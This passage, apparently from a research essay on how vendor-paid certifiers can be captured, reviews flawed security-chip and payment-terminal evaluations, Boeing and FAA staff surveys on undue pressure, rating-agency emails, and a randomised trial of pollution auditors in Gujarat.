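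The main drawback was the long delay, which usually left approved products one or two generations out of date. Commercial buyers did not want them, so the market stayed small and prices stayed high. Strictly evaluating an obsolete product may also do little for security if users need newer software to fix newly discovered flaws.

European governments began having vendors pay for evaluations, partly to save public money and partly to encourage competition. Anderson calls the change "a pernicious innovation" because it gave vendors a reason to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. He may be right, but the failures of later products can't show this, because other things changed at the same time. The evaluators were different, evaluations were shorter and the range of products was much wider, and any of these changes could have affected how many flaws went undetected.

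### A bank terminal and a paperclip

A card payment terminal has to protect the shopper's PIN from anyone who might tamper with the device, including the shop's staff. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, tested two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack.

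In both models, the PIN travelled unencrypted between the terminal and the customer's card. The same wire carried enough data to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card, which a thief could use in cash machines that did not read chips. The Ingenico had an unprotected compartment at the back, with small holes in the circuit board behind it. Drimer and colleagues reached the wire with a bent paperclip without setting off the alarm. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. They later tapped a terminal in a London shop for the BBC, with the owner's permission, and obtained a journalist's PIN.

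Both terminals had passed an evaluation for Visa. Visa accepted a terminal if planting a PIN-stealing device in it would take more than ten hours, cost over $25,000 or set off an alarm, or if defeating the alarm would cost over $25,000. With practice, the taps took minutes. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile that required it to resist such taps.

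The flaw was therefore within the scope of the evaluation. A strict laboratory should have found it, because a survey done mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's engineers, had already described the same kinds of weakness.

Drimer and colleagues add that the profile may have been impossible to meet, because a criminal could slip a thin circuit into the card slot and read the same data. They had not built the circuit, but they could not think of a defence that a small, cheap terminal could include. Even an impossible requirement would not excuse the laboratory, which could have failed the terminal or reported that no terminal could pass.

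The banks also had a reason to want the terminals approved. They saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts by issuing cards that could not encrypt the PIN. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, a bank could point to the certified equipment and blame the customer for being careless with the PIN. If anyone pressured the laboratory, it may have been the banks as much as the manufacturer.

### How the authorities responded

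Drimer and colleagues sent their findings to the companies and authorities in November 2007 and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences. Most answers came three months later, when the BBC was about to broadcast the attack. Ingenico did not answer, and Visa did not acknowledge the message.

APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective. It kept the terminals in use, arguing that the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It also refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it.

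A licensed laboratory evaluated the Ingenico terminal, but no national body certified it. APACS approved it itself, based on a secret report. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the Common Criteria in Britain, did not object to anyone calling such a product "Common Criteria evaluated", as long as they did not call it "certified".

No government body reviewed the laboratory's report, so the case is weaker evidence about the official process than it first appears, and better evidence about what happens without that review. GCHQ could not easily punish a laboratory whose name it did not know, but it could have stopped the banks from using the Common Criteria name. APACS was never independent of the banks, so they did not need to capture it, but it acted as a captured certifier would be expected to act by keeping its approval in place when it knew about the flaw.

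### ROCA and the hidden structure in Infineon's keys

In 2017, researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by Infineon, one of their largest manufacturers. The discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, reports that devices certified at EAL5+ had contained the flaw since at least 2012. The affected products included identity cards, passports and the chips that protect many laptops.

The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption system. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and it is safe only if nobody can work out what those primes are. Infineon's software did not choose them freely. It produced primes of the form

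p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random whole numbers. This is a quick way to find primes on a slow chip, because no number of this form is divisible by any of the small primes in M. But it also gives every prime a hidden structure. The researchers extended a known mathematical technique to exploit this, and could factor keys of 1,024 and 2,048 bits far faster than properly random ones, using only the public key.

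Specialists disagreed about whether the evaluators should have noticed the flaw. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post by the security company RSA, described it as subtle and only recently discovered. The cryptography blog cr.yp.to (2017) raised the possibilities that BSI had never told Infineon to justify its method, or that it had received a flawed justification and missed the problem. BSI had apparently not answered a journalist's questions.

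It would be unreasonable to expect a laboratory to invent the attack. But the formula was unusual, and anyone who had it could have calculated how much randomness it removed, so a strict evaluator should probably have asked for proof that the loss was harmless. Few people outside Infineon and its evaluators could have asked, because the company kept the formula secret. The case would suggest capture if an evaluator had raised the question and then dropped it to please the client, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

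A flaw in a smart card from another company, Athena, is easier to judge. In 2019, researchers announced Minerva, a group of attacks that recover a secret key from small differences in how long a device takes to sign messages. Janovsky and colleagues describe how the researchers traced Athena's flaw to certified software in the card's chip. The software offered both secure and fast functions, and its security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use. Athena's engineers had probably used the fast functions by mistake. Given the written warning, a careful laboratory should have checked which functions the card used, so carelessness explains the oversight at least as well as leniency does.

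### EUCLEAK and about 80 evaluations

Evaluators missed another flaw in Infineon's chips for even longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that an attacker with access to a chip could copy its secret signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years and that laboratories had missed it in about 80 demanding evaluations.

The flaw concerns ECDSA, a common method of signing digital messages. To sign a message, the chip picks a new secret number k and computes

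s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is a fingerprint of the message, r is a public number derived from k, d is the permanent secret key and N is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find d:

d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod N

The chip therefore has to calculate k⁻¹ without revealing k. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depends on the numbers involved. Those differences in timing were visible in the chip's emissions. The chip first multiplied k by a random number, or mask, so that the emissions revealed only the product. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so an attacker could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities.

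Roche worked out the pattern on a programmable smart card with a similar chip. He then extracted the key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. An attacker would have to open the device, record its emissions for a few minutes and then spend up to a day on the calculations. Roche still recommends using a YubiKey rather than no such device, because most thieves will never have physical access to it.

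The flaw was clearly within the scope of the evaluations, since protecting keys from this sort of measurement is a main purpose of the chip. It is less clear whether it was beyond the state of the art. Roche believes his attack is the first of its kind on the ordinary extended Euclidean algorithm. A paper from 2020 had noted that experts considered the algorithm safe, although researchers had already broken a related version. But the laboratories could read Infineon's source code, whereas Roche had to infer the method from emissions. A strict evaluator could have objected to the variable timing and the short mask without knowing how to exploit them.

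An honest mistake shared by the evaluators could explain why all 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. But the evaluations were not independent. Many covered new versions of the same chip with much the same software, and Janovsky and colleagues report that the laboratory that first evaluates a product usually handles later evaluations too. If the evaluators all believed the algorithm was safe, the 80 passes may amount to only a few separate judgements. A shared mistake could also explain much of the agreement between rating agencies before 2008.

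Infineon had a working repair three months after Roche contacted it. The company offered him a chip with the new software to check, but he declined because he could not confirm the repair without the source code. He left that to the evaluation laboratories, which he thought were in a better position to judge, even though he had just exposed their biggest oversight.

### Thousands of certificates at once

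Attacks on individual products cannot show how often evaluation fails, because researchers choose targets that they expect to break or that would attract attention. Janovsky and colleagues instead built software that collected the documents for 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them still active, and matched the products to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of known flaws.

The researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. That figure is probably too low, because their software could match only 684 certificates to any product name in the vulnerability database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, because products often enter the database when someone finds a flaw in them. Smart cards seldom appear there, so the researchers excluded them from the rest of the analysis.

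About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. The vendor may have repaired many of them in the version it submitted, but the documents often do not record whether it did, so it is often unclear whether laboratories ignored them. In one case that is harder to excuse, a vendor released an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. A search of the database should have revealed them. In several other updates, vendors argued that a vulnerability lay outside the security target, but their reasons were in a confidential report.

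Products certified at higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer known vulnerabilities (correlation −0.02), but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe (−0.28). The correlation with severity was slightly stronger (−0.34) for the part of the standard that covers the laboratory's own search for vulnerabilities.

This is some evidence that stricter evaluation helps, but the researchers did not compare similar products with and without it. Simple products can reach high evaluation levels more easily, and their simplicity may also mean they have fewer serious flaws. Companies that pay for a demanding evaluation may also already be more careful.

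Janovsky and colleagues write that laboratories have an incentive to pass products that should fail because vendors pay them. Their results do not test this, because nearly all the laboratories have the same incentive. But the documents usually name the laboratory, so researchers could use the same data to check whether products from laboratories that depend heavily on one vendor have more flaws later, and what happens when a vendor changes laboratories. This would be closer to the best studies of credit ratings, which measured how much business each client brought the agency.

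### Laboratories and their licences

A vendor's choice of laboratory would matter less if lenient laboratories lost their licences. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no such case, and a few years later Murdoch, Bond and Anderson still knew of none in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012). They report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business because of them. The Cambridge researchers are persistent critics of the system, their evidence is old, and a national body might have quietly let a licence lapse. But the risk of losing a licence can't do much to discipline laboratories if clients and competitors never see it happen.

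Drimer and colleagues suggest that national bodies hesitate to revoke a laboratory's licence because doing so casts doubt on every certificate they issued based on its reports, and may send evaluation work to other countries. A national body therefore shares the laboratory's interest in not finding mistakes, even if no vendor has ever influenced it.

A licence can also make a laboratory too eager to please the government. Anderson describes a trial of encryption software for the British health service, in which GCHQ wanted a system that would give the authorities access to the keys. A Danish product without such access cost £3,000 and worked, while a British defence contractor's product that provided it cost £100,000 and produced nothing usable. A laboratory with an evaluation licence then reported the reverse. Anderson did not know whether GCHQ had told the laboratory what to write or its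 staff had guessed what GCHQ wanted. This is only Anderson's account, but if it is right, the laboratory served its licensor at the Danish vendor's expense.

Drimer and colleagues proposed a penalty that would not depend on the authorities. Certificates for products that the public is forced to rely on would come with a reward for anyone who found a vulnerability, set at $10,000 for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The reward would make a lenient evaluation more likely to come to light. If the laboratory had to pay it, the laboratory would also lose money whenever someone found a flaw it had missed.

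### The case for the system

Davidson makes the best case for the existing arrangement. The national body, not the laboratory, decides whether to certify a product, and it would scrutinise a laboratory that did poor work. Without an independent evaluation, customers would have only the vendor's word. Davidson also argues that evaluation improves products, since vendors can start at a low evaluation level and tighten their development methods to reach a higher one.

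As an Oracle executive, Davidson had an interest in defending certificates that her company used in its marketing. Still, the argument that evaluation improves products is reasonable, and critics tend to overlook it. If a laboratory finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it before the product goes on sale, no outsider will discover it. Independent tests therefore reveal only the flaws that evaluation missed. However, not every vendor noticed a benefit. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, said, "We're just going through the motions."

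The argument that the national body has the final say is less convincing. A national body can notice a missing test or a report that lacks detail, but it relies mostly on what the laboratory tells it. BSI certified Infineon's chips repeatedly without catching either flaw. Its review may discourage obvious favours to vendors, but it is unlikely to catch a laboratory that failed to ask a difficult question.

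### Narrower choices in the United States and Europe

The United States has since reduced the vendor's control over the test. From around 2010, its scheme moved towards accepting only products that a laboratory could evaluate against a government-approved protection profile. These profiles specify the security functions and the tests, so a vendor cannot as easily leave out an awkward part of the product, and a lenient laboratory has less room for judgement. In 2014, the participating countries also narrowed their agreement, recognising each other's certificates only up to EAL2 unless the evaluation used a profile they had developed together.

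The vendor still chooses and pays the laboratory, and vendors help to write many of the protection profiles. A fixed list of tests also does little to catch unexpected flaws, and products with the ROCA or EUCLEAK flaws might have passed those tests every time.

The European Union has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, also based on the Common Criteria. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. National bodies had until February 2026 to finish evaluations begun under the old rules, so the EUCC is now the main route to a certificate in the EU. Under the EUCC, vendors must handle vulnerabilities found after certification, and the bodies that issue certificates at the higher of the scheme's two levels must review each other's work.

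The EUCC delegates more than the old system did in letting an accredited private body issue certificates at the lower level. Davidson's main reassurance, that a government has the final say, no longer applies to those products. The public authority can still supervise the private body and withdraw certificates, but it must first notice that something is wrong.

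## Surveys, testimony and internal records from certifying staff

When a certified chip has a flaw, the laboratory's staff may know whether they missed it or chose to ignore it, but the flaw alone is not enough to tell. Investigators in aviation and finance have asked many certifiers about their work. The certifiers' accounts are the most direct evidence of pressure, although some certifiers had jobs to protect and others had grievances.

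### How many Boeing representatives reported pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and more than 520 took part. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of them had experienced it more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that the survey covered employees on a range of airliners and that Boeing had not handed over the results with its other documents.

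The survey asked about "potential undue pressure", so the 39% could include people who felt uneasy about an ordinary disagreement as well as people whose managers had threatened them. Respondents blamed high workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert. All of these can cause pressure without a manager asking for a favourable finding.

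In the same survey, 29% worried about "consequences" if they reported such incidents, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019). Such fear of retaliation can keep people quiet even if they have never seen a colleague punished. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, but people can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it.

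Boeing had about 1,500 representatives acting for the FAA. If it invited all of them to take the survey, about a third replied, and roughly 200 reported pressure. That would be 14% of all representatives if none of those who did not reply had felt pressure, and 79% if all of them had. The true figure could be almost anywhere in that range, but even the lowest estimate means that about 200 representatives thought their employer might have pressured them.

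Later surveys gave similar results. In 2019, 44% of Boeing's respondents reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of respondents voiced concerns about undue influence. In a 2022 Boeing survey, 49% thought interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had worsened. In a survey that Boeing commissioned from an outside firm, 24.1% expressed some concern about retaliation, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

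These surveys used different questions and samples, so small changes between them mean little. But a large minority of respondents reported pressure before the crashes, after them, and after Congress tightened the law in December 2020. Pressure that continues after it is discovered is one sign of capture. The FAA also acted on some of the complaints. In August 2020, it proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million for putting undue pressure on employees who did safety work for the agency, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

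### The FAA's own staff

In late 2019, the FAA had MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, survey its aviation safety staff. MITRE's draft report is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*. Of 7,147 people invited, 1,814 (25%) replied, including at least 373 of the 1,311 in the aircraft certification service. MITRE also held focus groups with 93 employees and managers.

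| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| My front-line manager hears me when I raise a safety issue | 77% agreed |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | 69% agreed |
| Senior managers lead by example on safety | 53% agreed (41% in the certification service) |
| Industry has an appropriate level of influence on safety decisions | 39% agreed |
| The organisation holds senior managers accountable for their safety decisions | 37% agreed |
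| There are enough people and resources for safety | 27% agreed |
| The FAA bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure | 49% disagreed |
| The FAA delegates certification work appropriately | 43% disagreed |

Some answers were favourable, and FlightGlobal notes that MITRE saw a "good foundation for a strong safety culture". Staff trusted their immediate managers much more than senior ones, which fits the House committee's account of senior managers siding with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists. The low figure for resources also supports the view that understaffing caused some of the FAA's failures.

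MITRE put the margin of error at about two percentage points. This allows for chance, but assumes that the people who replied were otherwise like those who did not. If the two groups differ, the result suffers from non-response bias:

error = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Here r is the response rate, R is the share of respondents who hold a view, and N is the share of non-respondents who hold it. With a response rate of 25%, a ten-point gap between respondents and non-respondents produces an error of 7.5 points. For example, 49% of respondents disagreed that the FAA relies on data regardless of outside pressure. If only 39% of non-respondents disagreed, the figure for all staff surveyed was 41.5%. A larger sample would not reduce this error unless a larger share of the staff replied.

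The bias could go in either direction, because angry employees have more reason to fill in a survey and frightened ones have less. One focus group participant said that some invited colleagues had stayed away because they were afraid to speak out. The answers may also have been more negative because the MAX was still grounded and the FAA was under heavy criticism. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) attributes the complaint about delegation to 43% of employees without accounting for the three-quarters who never answered.

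### Careers and deadlines

The Senate report, by the committee's Democratic staff, presents the accounts of seven named whistleblowers. The account most relevant to delegation comes from Richard Kucera, who led a division of the ODA unit at the engine maker GE Aviation. While inspecting a new engine for the FAA, he identified 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve before it could add the engine to its production approval. He said his supervisor then threatened to fire him for endangering the schedule.

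Kucera gave the committee the "coaching plan" GE put him on after the engine's certification. The plan warned that he could lose his job if his performance did not improve. He took the plan to mean that he was responsible for the condition of engines he also had to inspect for the FAA. When he asked whether he would "own" the inspection plan for another engine, his supervisor said yes.

The document is better evidence than Kucera's memory alone, and the conflict of interest it describes exists whatever anyone's motives were. An inspector who must get an engine through on time has a reason to find fewer faults in it. GE could reasonably expect an experienced employee to warn colleagues about problems early, but it could have made someone else responsible for the deadline.

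A company can also weaken certification by leaving its certifiers too little time, even if it never asks them to change a finding. Kucera said that the only unit member handling such inspections at GE's Prague plant was overwhelmed by his other duties, and that managers could refuse to release staff for FAA work.

In 2023, a panel required by Congress began a broader review of Boeing. It examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* credits Boeing with reorganising its ODA unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that determines whom Boeing would furlough first. The panel did not need to show that any manager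 had retaliated to conclude that they had the opportunity.

Government employees also feared for their careers. They told MITRE that formal retribution was extremely rare, but that people who raised safety issues too often might lose a promotion or get an unwanted assignment. Such penalties are hard to prove because managers have many legitimate reasons to promote someone else.

Former Moody's employees gave similar accounts to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to examine the causes of the 2008 crisis. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president, testified that analysts' greatest fear when he joined Moody's in 1997 was getting a rating wrong, but that by the time he left it was being blamed for lost market share. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a team that rated CDOs, said managers understood that they could lose their jobs if they lost market share.

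Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the commission that he had seen no particular change in culture after the company became independent in 2000. Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's corporate bond ratings shifted after its stock listing, which fits Froeba's account better than McDaniel's.

### Going over the expert's head

FAA employees told MITRE that when they stood in the way of a company's deadline, the company complained to senior leaders or Congress. One said that firms "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Another compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Some said industry pressure had led managers to reverse engineers' recommendations and replace people with more accommodating ones.

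Some FAA managers, however, thought that certain specialists followed the regulations too literally, had not adapted to their new role and did not understand how the agency reached its decisions. A company is also entitled to appeal when an official is wrong. Appeals become a problem if only the company can make them, or if managers give way because of who is appealing.

Appeals also happen inside Boeing. One respondent to the FAA's 2021 inquiry described meetings in which a company expert would tell the representative that his position was flawed and that he could make the finding without involving the FAA. The respondent added, "This is something I have to stand up to often."

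Banks could ask rating agencies for a different analyst. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who had worked on CDOs at Moody's, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers had said several banks did not want him on their deals. A bank might object to a slow or difficult analyst as readily as to a strict one. But if managers often granted such requests, even analysts whom no bank had complained about would learn to avoid giving offence.

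### Blocked contact with the regulator

Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer and another of the Senate's whistleblowers, describes the reverse problem in his white paper *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*. He writes that Boeing's representatives had to get permission before contacting the FAA. The manager of GE's ODA unit told him that an FAA office had asked GE's representatives not to call because the office lacked the staff to answer questions.

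The effect on a worried representative may be the same in both cases, but the FAA's request to GE seems to have resulted from understaffing, not company control. Dostert's paper also recommends restoring the FAA's power to choose and supervise representatives directly, so he was arguing for a policy as well as reporting facts.

The FAA's 2021 inquiry, which included interviews with 32 Boeing employees, supports part of his account. The Senate Commerce Committee quotes the FAA's view that Boeing's culture appeared to hamper open communication between the company's representatives and the agency. This is stronger evidence than one engineer's complaint, though the FAA was also describing a failure of its own oversight.

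According to Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, European regulators asked Boeing in 2014 whether it knew of more cases in which pilots had responded badly when a 737's automatic throttle disconnected. Ewbank and a colleague found five events that might have had the same cause. He says his managers decided not to report them because they had not come through the formal safety process. Ewbank conceded that this might not be "completely unethical", but it shows how a company can use a narrow reading of a procedure to withhold information a regulator has asked for.

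### Lost deals and changed criteria

Messages that employees wrote at the time are less affected by hindsight than testimony given after a disaster. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report, includes many of them. In May 2004, an S&P employee reported that the agency had lost a large mortgage-bond deal to Moody's because it demanded much more protection against losses. That August, a colleague arranged a meeting about adjusting the criteria for some CDOs because of the continuing threat of losing deals.

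In 2005, another S&P employee complained that a new mortgage model could have been ready months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A mortgages were considered riskier than ordinary ones but less risky than subprime ones.) At Moody's, former manager Gary Witt told the crisis commission that banks threatened to take their business elsewhere "all the time".

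These messages come closer than the aviation surveys to showing that verdicts were altered, because they link the criteria to market share. However, a lost deal can also mean that an agency's criteria are too strict, and an annoyed employee may exaggerate. The subcommittee's staff chose the messages from millions of pages, so the selection cannot show how often analysts thought this way.

The agencies replied that committees decided ratings, which limited what any one analyst or manager could do. Committees offer less protection if all their members have the same incentives. S&P insisted that it had issued its ratings in good faith and that commercial considerations had not driven them. In 2015, it paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and a group of states, without admitting it broke the law.

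Much less evidence of this kind exists about security laboratories. Published statements about how vendors choose laboratories come mainly from vendors' executives, such as Davidson, and from outside critics, such as Paller and Shapiro. Even the strict laboratories' complaints of losing business reached the public second-hand, through Murdoch and colleagues. There seems to be no published survey of evaluators or collection of their internal messages.

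The lack of complaints from security evaluators is not reassuring, because nobody with the power to demand documents and call witnesses has looked for them. Congress used those powers after disasters in aviation and finance, which made the records public. A failed security certificate rarely has such visible consequences, and evaluators work under confidentiality agreements. They may face less pressure than rating analysts did, or they may never have had to testify.

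### From pressure to verdicts

People can feel pressure and resist it. The Boeing representative who described the meetings said he stood up to it, and Kucera reported the engine's faults even though doing so put his job at risk. Others may give in without noticing any pressure, particularly if they have come to see the company's view as common sense. The share of staff who report pressure could therefore be higher at an honest certifier than at a thoroughly captured one, where nobody disagrees with the client any more.

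By his account, Kolchinsky faced pressure at Moody's, but the ratings still became stricter after he resisted it. In 2007, he learned that the agency was about to downgrade many mortgage bonds, which would make its planned ratings of new CDOs unreliable. He testified that his manager would not act, so he went to the department responsible for rating policy, which changed the method. He later moved to a lower-paid job, which he described as a consequence of his resistance.

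FAA records on pilot training are ambiguous in a different way, because they show that officials changed their position but not why. In an internal email of May 2015, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published, an official in the FAA's training evaluation group wrote that computer-based training for the MAX would probably be insufficient. The group had been telling Boeing so for two years, yet the FAA later accepted a course that took about two hours. Boeing may have worn the officials down, but they had also planned test flights in which pilots qualified on the older 737 would fly the MAX, and the results could have changed their minds.

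Witnesses' estimates of what would have happened otherwise are weaker evidence still. Joe Jacobsen, a retired FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that six to eight of his experienced colleagues would have recognised the flaw in MCAS if Boeing had briefed them on the design. He may be right, but he made that estimate with hindsight.

To measure the effect of pressure on verdicts, researchers would need to link reports of pressure to particular findings and then recheck those findings. If pressured certifiers made more errors in the company's favour, and the products were otherwise similar, pressure would be the likely cause. Anonymous surveys can't be used this way because, to protect employees, they remove the information that would link an answer to a certificate.

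Existing records would allow a partial test. The FAA told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its engineers' internal dissent appears on the signature sheets of its correspondence and of its issue papers, which record its position on difficult certification questions. Researchers could use these sheets to count how often managers overruled specialists in the company's favour and how often against it, then compare later safety corrections in the two groups. The 2020 law also requires an annual survey of the FAA's safety staff. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a new questionnaire for it. If reports of outside pressure and decisions overruling specialists in the company's favour became less frequent together, that would be better evidence than either record alone.

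## Experiments and rule changes that altered who pays, chooses or certifies

A certifier who complains of pressure cannot say what the verdict would have been without it. To find out, someone has to remove the firm's power to choose, pay or employ its certifier and see whether the verdicts change. Economists have run one large randomised trial of this kind, on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence for aviation and credit ratings comes from changes that companies and governments made for reasons other than research.

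### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996, its High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and air emissions, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

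The audit system had several safeguards that reformers recommend elsewhere. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

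Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years from 2009 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
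- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, which let the researchers measure how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

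### Effects on reports and emissions

The ordinary audits greatly understated the plants' pollution. For airborne dust, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit, with 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Auditors reported many readings just inside the limit, but the back-checks did not show the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues used this to test two explanations in which the auditors' readings would have been accurate. Plants might have cleaned up only as much as they had to, or a captured regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the cluster would have appeared in the back-checks too. Honest error is also a poor explanation, because it should have produced false failures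 about as often as false passes. Low fees can explain why auditors did not measure, but not why the numbers they made up nearly always passed.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors still skewed their results, since 39% of the dust readings in audits fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants where the central fund paid it than at plants that had hired it themselves. This suggests that the difference between the systems did not arise simply because better auditors volunteered for the new one. The result is probably the best evidence in any field that false verdicts can come from the terms on which certifiers work, and not only from the kind of people who become certifiers.

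About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and it falls by a third to a half when the researchers cap the most extreme values.

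An honest audit report gives a plant a reason to change only if the regulator will act on it, which probably explains why only the worst polluters responded. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and yields $7,300 per plant in benefits. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

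### Separating payment from the rest

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system received all the changes together. There were too few plants to test each change separately. The central fund changed both who paid the auditors and how much they earned, since its fee of 45,000 rupees was nearly twice the usual one.

A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher, but doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor who kept inventing readings would therefore have made more profit than one who started measuring, as long as nobody checked.

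Back-checks raised p, the chance that a false verdict comes to light. If a back-check always exposes a false reading, and the colleges repeat one reading in five, an auditor gains from lying only if the lie brings in more than a fifth of what he would lose if exposed. The scheme set no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year, but auditors may have expected inaccurate reports to lose them future work, and their reports improved from the start.

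The parts also seem to depend on each other. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If a fund assigns auditors but pays them too little, they will still skip the sampling.

Two comparisons give some idea of what individual parts of the new system contributed, but neither was randomised, so they are much weaker evidence than the main result. When auditors under the new system began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a decline. Audit firms also reported more accurately at ordinary plants, which still chose and paid them, after one of their clients had recently been back-checked. This suggests that checking helps even when the certified firm still pays the certifier.

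Pollution readings are also easier to back-check than most certifiers' judgements, because a second team can take the same sample at the same outlet a few days later with the same equipment. Random assignment would cost more in fields where a certifier needs months to learn a client's product, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer in such cases. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

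### When S&P began charging issuers

A change at S&P comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

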